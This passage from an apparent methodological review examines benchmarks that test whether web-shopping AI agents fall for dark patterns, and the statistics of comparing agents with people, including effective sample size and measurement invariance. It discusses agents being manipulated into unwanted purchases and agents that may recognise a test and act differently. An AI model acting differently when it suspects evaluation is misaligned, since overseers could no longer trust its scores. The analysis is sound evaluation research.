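| Browser Use | 69 | 60 | 77 |
| DoBrowser | 46 | 46 | 64 |
| VisualWebArena | 31 | 19 | 31 |
| WebArena | 15 | 23 | 22 |
| Agent-E | 12 | 30 | 28 |

Agent-E avoided the pattern in 88% of trials, a higher rate than people reached in either SusBench or DECEPTICON. But in 66% of trials it neither fell for the pattern nor completed the task. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such failures by the three weakest agents. In most, the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up before the pattern could take effect. For example, an agent that never reaches the checkout can't pay for a warranty the shop slipped into its cart.

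Counting only completed trials raises the rate at which dark patterns work on Agent-E from 12% to 28%. This only partly corrects the comparison, because the tasks a weak agent completes are probably the easier ones. In an extreme case, GLM-4.5V completed no tasks when it received only the coordinates of clickable elements, and dark patterns worked on it 6.7% of the time.

### When following the cue is a fair answer

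The air fryer task asked for "the best" one without giving a criterion, so the agent had to find one on the page. A best-seller label or a claim that many people are buying a product is some evidence of quality, though weak. In another of the DECEPTICON traces, an agent compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90. It chose the one listed as reduced from $1,669.99 because the higher original price suggested better value or quality. Cuvin and colleagues count this as misplaced trust in a dark pattern. The agent was gullible, but a person asked to justify a choice between two similar machines might give much the same reason.

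Unlike a request for "the best air fryer", TrickyArena's shopping tasks can ask for the cheapest, newest or best-rated product, so the agent's choice can be checked against the user's own standard. If the task asks for the best-rated product and the agent buys a lower-rated sponsored item from the top of the list, it has made a mistake.

This may explain part of the disagreement over social proof. Popularity has no bearing on whether to add SusBench's unrequested protection plan, but it gives some reason to choose one product over another when all of them fit the request. This difference may matter less to people because experience has taught them to discount such messages, or because they have tastes of their own. Comparing the benchmarks can't settle this, since they differ in much besides wording. But wording could plausibly account for a large share of the gap, given that the ABxLab agents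 were sensitive to a single sentence about the user's trust in experts.

Control pages are also harder to use in choice tasks. If a researcher removes the pop-up for Air Fryer B, the air fryer is presumably still for sale, and some agents would buy it anyway. Yet Cuvin and colleagues recorded no failures on the control pages. Either the other products in such tasks were always clearly better, or buying the promoted product didn't count as a failure once the promotion was removed. In the second case, the failure rate on the manipulated page includes purchases that agents would have made without the manipulation.

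An item's instructions can ask for the behaviour that the item penalises. One sample task in SusBench is to order a large pizza with one topping and "Keep all the other options as default." If the order page has a preselected extra, an agent that leaves it selected is doing what the user said. Guo and colleagues do not specify which dark pattern this task leads to, so the wording may be harmless. People received the same instruction, but they might take it to mean "nothing fancy" and still remove a paid extra, whereas an agent might follow it literally.

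Agents also receive standing instructions on top of the task. Four of the six agents in DECEPTICON had a prompt telling them not to interact with "useless web elements like Login, Sign-in, donation". This could help them ignore a request to create an account. But if a site adds a donation to the cart, the agent has to interact with it to remove it. Cuvin and colleagues give an unrequested donation left in the cart as an example of an agent ignoring a dark pattern. If that agent was one of the four, it may have left the donation there because of its prompt.

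### What counts as falling for it

People and agents both score lowest in SusBench on Hidden Information. In one item, a product page has a line reading "See extra fee of the product", and the fee appears only after a click. A respondent who never clicks the line fails. This rule measures whether the respondent opens the notice, which is only loosely related to whether the hidden fee misled them. A shopper who doesn't click because they don't mind a small fee would fail, and so would an agent that doesn't click because it has already read the fee in the page's code.

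The template for the same category instead describes a cookie notice with some of its text hidden and a tiny grey button for rejecting all cookies. The respondent passes by pressing that button, whether or not they have read the hidden text. Someone who rejects cookies by habit and never opens fee notices would pass this item and fail the one about fees. The category average combines the two scoring rules, so it is hard to say what a higher or lower average would mean.

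Scoring is also a problem when an agent stops to ask the user, which is often the best response to a doubtful offer. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent did this frequently in SusBench. To keep the trials moving, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer in the user's place. It said yes to requests for permission and no to offers of further help, and otherwise gave brief guidance, such as to do what seemed most appropriate. If the agent asked whether it might add a protection plan, the simulated user would agree and the trial would count as a failure, though a real user might well have refused. Guo and colleagues do not report how many failures this caused, but the rule can only make a cautious agent look worse.

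Step limits can bias results in either direction. DECEPTICON's limit of 15 steps was enough for the control pages, but a dark pattern may make the task longer. An agent that runs out of steps before paying avoids the hidden charge, while one that runs out while trying to cancel a subscription leaves the user subscribed, which is the outcome an obstructive design is meant to produce. The same limit could therefore lower the failure rate for sneaking and raise it for obstruction, even if the agent responds to both kinds of manipulation in the same way.

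Finally, researchers have to decide how to treat trials with no clear outcome. Guo and colleagues excluded them. In some, a coffee shop was closed because the agent had visited its site at night, and in others the respondent skipped the page with the pattern. An agent might also keep reloading a page with a pop-up until it ran out of attempts, which could count as a clumsy form of avoidance.

OpenAI's agent had the largest share of trials excluded, at 12.8%. Its avoidance rate of 63.7% would fall to 55.5% if all of those trials counted as failures and rise to 68.3% if all counted as avoidance. The same calculation for people gives a range of only 65.1% to 68.6%. Depending on how the excluded trials are counted, the agent could be anywhere from 13 points worse than people to 3 points better. The true difference is probably nearer the middle of that range, but the range is wider than the published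 gap of about four points.

### Respondents who suspect a test

Four people in SusBench suspected that the researchers had planted the dark patterns. One had noticed the same design on different websites, and another thought that a single pop-up looked made for the experiment. A third found the pop-ups realistic but said that being in a study had made her more alert to them. Guo and colleagues also recorded the agents' reasoning but do not report whether any agent had similar suspicions.

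Artificial websites contain many clues that they aren't real. TrickyArena has a text box in the corner of every site, and each task ends with an instruction to type any answers there. In DECEPTICON, one agent's cart total was $928.20 for a gaming headset stand and some packaging. The agent noted that this was higher than it had expected, attributed the price to quality materials and proceeded to checkout. Other models might conclude that the shop isn't real, and might then take more care than they would with a customer's money, or less, since nobody would pay.

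Cuvin and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the web address in the prompt for GLM-4.5V, which made almost no difference. Dark patterns worked 66.7% of the time when the address was "shoppingwebsite.com" and 65.0% when it was "evilwebsitetryingtotrickyou.com". An explicit warning had more effect. When the researchers added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the prompt and told the agents to avoid them, the rate fell from 70.8% to 60.3% for GPT-5 and from 78.5% to 59.6% for GPT-4o. The improvement was greatest for urgency and social proof. If a model that recognises a test reacts as these agents did to a warning, its scores will rise more in some categories than in others. Two models with the same weaknesses could then have different profiles because one was more likely to recognise the test.

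## What counts as a respondent when the test-taker is a model

Comparing people with agents takes more than good items. Statistical checks of measurement invariance and differential item functioning (DIF) also need many separate respondents who differ on the trait. DIF occurs when respondents from different groups answer an item differently even though they are matched on the trait. A sample of 200 people contains 200 individuals, some easier to fool than others, but it is less clear what 200 separate agents would be. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), which calls for tests designed specifically for AI, lists as an open problem whether a model should count as an individual, a population or something else.

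### Why a rerun is not a new respondent

In many measurement models, an item score is a baseline, plus the respondent's trait level multiplied by the item's sensitivity to the trait, plus noise. The evidence for a trait is that scores on different items rise and fall together across respondents. If 200 respondents are 200 runs of one language model, the trait level is constant and only the noise varies. Differences in trait level therefore can't make the scores rise and fall together, and more runs can't show whether the items measure one trait, several or none.

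The noise comes from the way language models produce text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next word fragments, and the software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. The random picks in one run do not carry over to the next, unlike a shopper's distrust of pop-ups, which will probably still be there next week.

Halimeh and colleagues acknowledge this about their own shopping experiment. Its 3,600 simulated agents, each "conceptually modelled after a human participant", were 300 runs of each of six models in each of two reasoning settings. In their statistical analysis, the researchers allowed each run its own tendency to choose the promoted product, and these tendencies varied. But they attribute the variation to sampling randomness and to consistency among the six choices within a run, "rather than durable participant-level heterogeneity".

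An agent's consistency within a run can look like a trait. Its earlier steps usually stay in its prompt, so if it happens to remark on the first page that the shop seems pushy, it may be more careful on the next ten. Starting a fresh session for each item prevents this carryover.

Some runs of the same model barely differ. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, with random sampling on, and had to drop 18 items because the answers never varied. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that estimates of item difficulty are unreliable when simulated test-takers vary too little, especially for easy items that nearly all of them pass. Reruns can still help with rougher work, such as screening questions. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), 150 simulated respondents based on GPT-3.5 were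 about as useful as 50 people for a first screening of college algebra questions, although no single model matched the spread of human ability.

### How much information 120 runs contain

Counting runs as if they were independent participants is called pseudoreplication. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares it to having one person read 40 sentences and reporting 40 participants. Survey statisticians have long had a correction for such clustered data, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work of 1965. If n is the total number of runs, m the number of runs per model and r the correlation between runs of the same model, the effective sample size is

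n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The correlation r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between models. One DIF study of chatbots pooled 120 runs. Suppose 120 runs come from six models, with 20 runs each, and r = 0.8. Dividing 120 by 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2 gives about 7, so the runs carry about as much information as 7 independent respondents. A standard error calculated as if all 120 runs were independent is too small by a factor of about four.

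| Design | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models, 20 runs each | 25.0 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| 6 models, 1,000 runs each | 29.9 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| 30 models, 4 runs each | 75.0 | 48.0 | 35.3 |

More runs per model soon stop helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of models divided by r. Spreading the same 120 runs over 30 models helps far more. The values of r here are illustrative, and a benchmark would have to estimate r from its own data.

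The difference matters when researchers generalise. Halimeh and colleagues estimate that agents with reasoning turned off kept a preselected product 92% of the time, with an interval of 91% to 93%. But the rate was 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The interval is reasonable for the average of these six models, but six others could easily have a different average.

Lin suggests using at least 20 models in analyses that estimate how much models vary, and treating results from fewer than five models as only descriptive. SusBench tested four models, DECEPTICON six and ABxLab 17.

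### Models, configurations and families

A model is more like a human respondent than a single run is, because its weights stay the same between runs and differ from those of other models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly treats each model as one individual. A tester who does this averages each model's runs into one score per item, and can then check whether models that fail one urgency item also tend to fail the others.

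But a model can't shop without software, and the software can change the result a good deal, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 on the disguised ads in SusBench. For a customer, the relevant unit is therefore the configuration, meaning the model together with its software and settings. Configurations support practical claims about products, but testing six models on five programs with two reasoning settings gives 60 configurations and still only six respondents. TrickyArena's main comparison has the opposite limitation. Its six agents all ran on GPT-4o, so it shows how results vary with the software but not with the model.

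A model family, such as all the models from one developer, is a poor choice of respondent because its members can differ widely. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and placed each model on the main dimension along which their answers differed. Scores ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. A result for one member of a family may therefore be a poor guide to another.

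Different models are also not fully independent of each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did accurate models from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

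Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead people and models alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. They also warn that the number of developers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. Shared training data is one likely reason models do so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and attributes them partly to the large portions of the public internet that all three learned from.

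The evidence of shared errors comes from quizzes and forecasting, but models that learned about online shops from the same web pages could well share weaknesses to dark patterns too. If they do, even counting each model once overstates the effective sample size. Halimeh and colleagues tested six models, two from each of three developers. If susceptibility had a correlation of 0.5 between models from one developer, the same formula would give an effective sample size of four.

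### A population that keeps changing

A claim that "agents" are more susceptible to manipulation than people requires a population of agents, and there is no obvious list to sample from. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard has about 4,500 models, many of them built on a few pretrained ones. A random sample from it would contain many closely related models, and probably few that anyone uses for shopping. A sample weighted by use would consist mostly of a few commercial products. The two samples could lead to different conclusions.

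The population of models also changes quickly. Lin cites research that found that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions, and Halimeh and colleagues warn that developers may update a model without changing its name. Findings from a sample of 2025 models may therefore apply much less well to the agents that have replaced them than findings from a 2025 human sample apply to people in 2026.

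*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even tens or hundreds of language models can give much less precise item estimates than large human samples do, and that abilities which don't follow a normal distribution add to the difficulty. Researchers may pool old and new models to get more respondents, but if the older ones are mostly weak and the newer ones mostly strong, the pooled distribution has two peaks, unlike the single-peaked normal distribution that many statistical models assume.

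Two peaks can also make unrelated items look related. Suppose that older models pass each of two items 20% of the time and newer models 80% of the time, and that within each generation, passing one item is unrelated to passing the other. In a pool with equal numbers of older and newer models, the two items correlate at 0.36. The tester might take this for a shared trait of resistance to manipulation, but it could reflect better clicking, better reading or anything else that improved between generations.

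### Models that play people

Another way to get more respondents is to assign personas, for example by telling a model to answer as a 45-year-old woman who manages a warehouse. The tester can control and repeat the differences this creates between runs. But they are differences in how one model portrays different people.

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a study presented in April 2026, tested AI personas for differential item functioning (DIF). GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered a standard depression questionnaire as people of different demographic groups. Their answers showed DIF by gender, but the pattern did not match human data. Further analysis suggested that the DIF came more from sampling variation than from the wording of the items. Anyone who used these personas to find unfair items for human respondents would risk removing the wrong ones.

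More detailed profiles don't solve the problem. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item workplace survey. Some effects were realistic; for example, changing the job role in a profile moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the human difference of 0.46. But each simulated respondent's answers varied too little (a standard deviation of 0.79, against 1.19 for people), and a simple classifier could separate every model's answers from the human ones. The simulated data also showed significant effects on four of seven causal pathways where the human data showed none. This is a serious flaw for invariance testing, which relies on the relationships between answers.

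Personas sometimes add almost no variation. *R.U.Psycho* (2025) collected 5,750 questionnaire responses per model from male and female personas of five ethnicities and found almost no significant differences between the personas.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to judging personas by invariance, because invariance often fails between human populations too. It calls such tests "trivial and irrelevant" as a sign of what a model can do. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to see how well a model plays a character. But a researcher who wants to use personas in place of human respondents still needs their answers to have the same structure as people's. In agent tests, a persona works better as an experimental condition, like the user descriptions in ABxLab, than as a respondent.

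### When the claim is about one model

Much of this difficulty disappears if the claim is only about one deployed agent. A company choosing a shopping agent doesn't need to know whether the agent is typical of language models. If a million customers use the same agent, its weaknesses affect all of them, so its failure rate is worth knowing. The tester then generalises from the pages in the test to other pages the agent will visit, which requires many items rather than many respondents. Lin recommends this approach when only a few models are available.

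Repeating the same items adds little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven open models each judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the balanced set of items, repeated judgements of the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. DECEPTICON ran each of its 600 generated tasks ten times per agent. If the correlations were similar there, the 6,000 trials per agent would carry as much information as roughly 640 to 1,090 independent ones. That is still a large sample, but most of the information would come from the 600 different tasks.

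Items can be too similar as well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size. A benchmark of 250 pages made from ten templates would then provide about as much information as 74 independent pages.

Whether there is enough data therefore depends on the claim. Twenty runs of one agent on one checkout page, each started afresh, give 20 independent observations of how that agent handles that page, but close to a single observation of how it handles checkout pages in general, or of how agents in general handle that page. Testing one model on thousands of varied pages still can't establish that a category such as urgency corresponds to a single trait on which agents differ, because with only one model,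 there are no differences between respondents to analyse.

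## Testing measurement invariance between people and agents

Suppose a tester did have enough independent agents. The next question would be whether an agent and a person who are equally resistant to manipulation can expect the same scores. The psychometrician William Meredith defined this condition, measurement invariance, in 1993. Slightly simplified from the version that Sühr and colleagues give in their 2026 position paper, it is

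F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

X stands for the item scores and F for their probability distribution. Invariance requires people and agents with the same trait level to have the same distribution of scores. The test can be invariant even if agents are far more gullible on average, as long as they score like equally gullible people.

Nobody can observe the trait, so testers check the condition through a model of how the trait produces scores. The usual one is the linear factor model:

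item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the item's score at a trait level of zero. The loading is how many points the score changes per unit of the trait, and the error is noise. Testers then check, in order, whether four features of this model are the same in both groups.

| Level | What must be the same | What a tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Number of traits, and which items depend on which | How the items group together |
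| Metric | Loadings as well | How widely the trait varies, and how it relates to other things |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Scores with equal precision in both groups |

If all four levels of invariance hold and the errors are normally distributed, people and agents with the same trait value have the same distribution of scores, which is Meredith's condition. A claim that agents are more susceptible than people compares averages, so it requires scalar invariance.

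Configural invariance does not seem to guarantee that a test measures the same construct in all groups, although Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen (2026) write in *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions* that it does. Scores on pop-up items could rise and fall together among people because some distrust sellers more than others, and among agents because some click more accurately. Each group would then show a single trait, but the trait would differ between people and agents.

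### A one-point gap with no difference in the trait

Suppose a test scores resistance from 0 to 10 in three categories: preselected boxes, claims of popularity and pop-ups. All the loadings are 1, and people and agents have the same average trait level, set at zero. The intercepts are 5, 5 and 5 for people but 5, 5 and 2 for agents, because agents' clicks often miss the small close buttons on the pop-ups. People average 5 overall and agents 4, so agents look one point less resistant even though their average trait level is the same.

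A tester who sees only the scores can partly detect this. Because all loadings are 1, a real difference in the trait would shift the three averages equally. The gaps between the groups are 0, 0 and 3, so a model with equal intercepts won't fit. The obvious fix is to let the pop-up intercept differ between the groups and use the other two categories as anchors, which correctly shows no difference in the trait.

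But the averages would fit just as well if the agents' trait level were 3 points lower and their intercepts were 8, 8 and 5. Then pop-ups would be the only fair category, and something in the other two would be making agents look better than they are. The tester can't tell from the scores which account is right, so they have to experiment with the pages, for example by enlarging the close buttons.

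An artifact that affects every category equally is worse, because no invariance test would detect it. If clumsy clicking lowered agents' scores by 3 points in all three categories, agents would average 2, 2 and 2, just as they would if the trait itself differed.

### How the test works

Researchers usually test the levels of invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which items should depend on which trait, then fit this model to both groups at once, letting the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. If the model reproduces how the items vary together, the configural level holds. They then refit it with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well, and finally with equal error variances too. Each of these levels holds if the added restriction makes the fit only slightly worse.

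Two measures of fit are common. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, and its best value is 0.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public support for military AI in nine countries, applies this procedure. When all the items were modeled as measuring one trait, the CFI was .982 at the configural level, .980 with equal loadings and .965 with equal intercepts. The first drop was negligible, but the second exceeded the conventional limit of .01, so average support was not comparable across the nine countries. When the researchers split the scale into two traits, the second drop shrank to .009, just within the limit, so the result depends on how many traits the model assumes.

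Whether a scale passes also depends on how large a drop in CFI is allowed. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows up to .02 for equal loadings and .01 for equal intercepts, while Baghaei and colleagues allow only .004 at either step. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) found a drop of .0079 when it set the intercepts equal for respondents in the United States and Singapore, and concluded that its media literacy scale works alike in both. The scale would have failed under the stricter limit. However, Baghaei and colleagues took their limits from simulations with 10 or 20 groups of 600 to 6,000 respondents each, so those limits are a poor guide for comparing several hundred people with a few dozen models.

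### When an item has only two outcomes

Most items in agent tests are scored pass or fail, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge can be a simplification. The linear model doesn't suit them because it would predict pass rates above 100% for very resistant respondents. Testers instead assume an unobserved tendency to resist, equal to loading × trait + error. The respondent passes when this tendency exceeds a threshold, which replaces the intercept.

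For example, suppose an item has a loading of 1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A respondent with a trait level of zero passes the item 50% of the time if its threshold is 0 and 16% of the time if its threshold is 1. If the threshold is 0 for people and 1 for agents, people and agents at this trait level will have avoidance rates of 50% and 16%, even though they are equally resistant. Scalar invariance therefore requires equal thresholds as well as equal loadings.

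The levels are also harder to tell apart. The chance of passing depends on (loading × trait − threshold) / standard deviation of the error, so doubling the loading, the threshold and the standard deviation together leaves every pass rate unchanged. Agents whose errors have twice the standard deviation of people's therefore produce the same data as agents whose errors have the same standard deviation as people's but whose loading and threshold are half as large.

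Items that everyone passes add nothing to the analysis. People in SusBench avoided every False Hierarchy pattern, so their results can't show whether that category has anything in common with the others.

### Whether people have such a trait

An invariance test assumes that people have a trait that agents might share. Dark-pattern taxonomies aren't evidence of such a trait, because they classify designs rather than people's responses to them. There may be no human trait of susceptibility to a category such as sneaking, or to dark patterns in general.

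Research on cognitive biases gives some reason for doubt, since Mathur and colleagues explain most of their dark patterns by such biases. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* tested people on eight biases and found low correlations between them. Two factors accounted for only 22% of the variation in scores, and the sunk cost fallacy, which Mathur and colleagues use to explain Hidden Costs, was related to neither. The data only just missed the usual minimum standard for factor analysis, so the result is tentative. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* also found that people who are more susceptible to one bias are not similarly susceptible to others. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, different versions of the tasks for the same biases produced very different factor structures.

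These studies tested people on decision problems rather than deceptive websites, where responses might correlate more strongly. Until someone checks, giving people a single score for "susceptibility to dark patterns" means assuming a trait that the most closely related evidence doesn't support.

Psychologists have also built scales from responses. To measure what makes people comply with fraudulent offers, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, gave about 140 questions from established questionnaires to 779 online workers and kept the 54 that worked best. Ten factors accounted for 59% of the variation in answers from a random 500 of these respondents. The same ten-factor structure fitted the other 279 fairly well (RMSEA .050, CFI .894) and a later sample of 6,609 people better (RMSEA .026, CFI .938).

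Two of the ten factors, social influence and consistency, correspond to persuasion principles. Most of the others, such as self-control, premeditation and sensation seeking, describe the person rather than the message. A shopper with little self-control might give in to a countdown timer, a flattering testimonial and a guilt-inducing button, which a manipulation taxonomy would put in three different categories. The factors also partly reproduce the questionnaires from which Modic and colleagues took their questions, so there may be other natural ways to divide up susceptibility.

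The scale relies on self-report, and its link to behaviour is modest. In the later sample, its ten subscales explained about 10% of the variation in whether people had found any of ten common scams believable. The subscales and that judgement together explained only 7% of the variation in whether people had responded to a scam. Both outcomes were also self-reported.

Alnunu, Amin and Abu-Rayya (2021) ran a similar test on six of Cialdini's principles in *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims*, giving 1,315 people a 26-item questionnaire. Five principles formed distinct factors, but the items for liking did not group together, so the researchers dropped them. People who were more open to reciprocity also tended to be more open to commitment (a correlation of .46), but not to authority (−.03). An overall persuasion score would therefore combine largely unrelated tendencies.

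Alnunu and colleagues also compared their respondents' average for reciprocity, 6.29 out of 7, with an average of 5.7 for East Asians in another study, and inferred that Arab Muslims respond more to reciprocity. The inference requires equal intercepts in the two groups, and they report no test of this, although they had translated the questionnaire into Arabic. Researchers often run such tests on human scales. In *Validation of the brief version of the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale*, for example, Tang, Lam and Garrett tested a short form of Modic and colleagues' scale for invariance across age and gender in Canada.

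A category can be useful even if no trait lies behind it. The position paper by Sühr and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of measurement model. In a reflective model, the trait causes the item scores, as when distrust of sellers leads a shopper both to untick boxes and to close pop-ups. The scores should then rise and fall together. In a formative model, the items make up the construct:

construct = constant + sum of (weight × item score) + remainder

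A shopper's total losses to dark patterns are a construct of this kind. The total includes unwanted insurance and a late booking fee, whether or not people who pay one tend to pay the other.

Many benchmark categories may be formative. Such categories don't have the loadings and intercepts that an invariance test compares. A tester can still compare people's and agents' scores directly if both groups face the same pages with the same weights. But the result applies only to those pages, and adding or removing one changes what the score means.

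### What happened with personality questionnaires

No published study appears to have fitted an invariance model to manipulation data from people and agents, and the existing benchmarks don't have suitable data for one. DECEPTICON's 200 human participants completed 1,600 trials across six categories, or about eight per person. DECEPTICON tested only six agents, which is too few to estimate how the six categories vary together.

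The nearest evidence comes from personality tests. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. The questionnaire asks about each trait in both directions, so a respondent who agrees with a statement about being extraverted should disagree with one about being introverted, but the models often agreed with both.

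To measure the tendency to agree, the researchers reversed the scores for the negatively worded items and subtracted their average from that of the positively worded ones. The difference is close to zero for the average person and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The other two models were well outside the normal human range (p < .005).

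Manipulation tests can have a similar problem. If declining an offer counts as a pass on every item, an agent that declines everything gets a perfect score. Only items where the user would want the agent to accept can reveal this.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a 60-item questionnaire covering five personality traits and collected 100 completed questionnaires in each set-up. The answers hardly varied without some prompting, so in most set-ups the model played invented personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga. Human answers to this questionnaire fall into five clear groups of items, one for each trait, but none of the models' answers did. The table gives the CFI for three versions of the factor model when each persona answered all the questions in one conversation.

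| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .79 | .90 | .71 |
| GPT-4 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| GPT-3.5 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| Llama 2 | .49 | .61 | .32 |

The usual standard is at least .95, and the human data also fall below it. With one factor per trait, the factor model fits GPT-4's answers about as well as people's. The two differ most clearly when the model divides each trait into facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, which improves the fit for people but makes it much worse for GPT-4. The human figure in the last column is a rougher comparison because it comes from the 50-item questionnaire. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree made the fit acceptable or nearly acceptable for the human data, but the calculation found no solution for any of the language models.

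Sühr and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is not invariant between people and these models. They did not compare loadings and intercepts in a multi-group analysis, because no language model's data had passed the configural stage. Simpler checks can mislead, such as Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency between items. Alpha was .94 for Llama 2 and .87 for people, even though the assumed structure fitted Llama 2's answers very badly. A high alpha for a manipulation benchmark would therefore not show that its items measure one trait.

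This evidence has a weak sample, because 100 personas played by GPT-4 are not 100 independent models. The later position paper by Sühr and colleagues has the same problem in its worked example, which compares how one item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, loads on open-mindedness. The loading was .60 for people and .25 for GPT-4, so the trait accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6% in GPT-4's. But the GPT-4 figure comes from 100 reruns of one model, which could produce a low or arbitrary loading even if the item worked well across different models.

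Other researchers have hesitated for similar reasons. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) at first rejected factor analysis because varying the prompt did not create enough random individual variation. It later ran a separate factor analysis for each of the 13 models whose answers correlated enough to analyse. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the full sequence of invariance tests, but it compared men and women simulated by a language model, so the results could not show how real people compare with models. The test of equal loadings passed, while requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI from .953 to .932.

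### Attitude scales and behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They did not use personas. They checked whether the scores had the expected relationships with each other and with behaviour. They did not attempt a factor analysis, since they saw no clear way to define a sample of models.

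The scores correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). These estimates are imprecise because there were only 17 models. The true correlation between sexism and racism could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly .8.

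The questionnaire scores did not predict how the models behaved when they wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and advised on moral dilemmas. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words such as "warm". The answers also depended on the format. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

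Manipulation benchmarks have one advantage over questionnaires because they record what an agent does on a page. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't, and a checkout page is more like the request for a letter. But their result is still a reason for caution about applying human category names to agents, because the scores had roughly the relationships that human theory predicts and yet didn't indicate what the models would do.

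### How much a failed test would matter

In its discussion of personas, *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* replies that invariance often fails between groups of people too. Baghaei and colleagues found such failures when they tested 33 questionnaire scales on about 194,000 students and teachers in 32 education systems. Nineteen scales failed at the configural level, and only one reached the scalar level.

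The results were far better when the same data were analyzed with item response theory, a related approach that checks how far the answers in each country depart from one common curve per item. Nearly all the scales passed, but Baghaei and colleagues allowed departures of up to .25. All 33 scales had at least one item in at least one country above .10, the limit that the psychometricians Oliveri and von Davier had recommended. A report that a benchmark "passed" an invariance test therefore means little unless it gives the method and the limit.

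If a scale fails invariance tests between countries, that is a reason to distrust comparisons of those countries' averages, but it doesn't make comparing people with agents any safer. Invariance can also hold when only two groups are compared, as it did for the media literacy scale, though that result had its own limits.

Partial invariance may be enough. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) explains that researchers can let the faulty items differ between groups and compare average trait levels using the remaining anchor items. This repair worked in the pop-up example, but in both cases someone has to know which items are sound. A few safe anchors are often easy to suggest when both groups are people reading the same questions, but this is harder when one group sees a page and the other receives its code.

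The last reply is that prediction doesn't need invariance. A company doesn't have to assume any trait to count how often its own agent buys unwanted insurance. Sühr and colleagues accept in their position paper that benchmarks can also rank models usefully without measuring a trait. In image recognition, the ranking of models carried over to new versions of two well-known tests, although the models' accuracy did not.

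But they point out that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a gap between models and people on one task may not hold on another. For example, predicting DECEPTICON's social proof rates from those in SusBench would have given fairly close results for people but very wrong ones for GPT-5.

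## Testing single items for differential functioning

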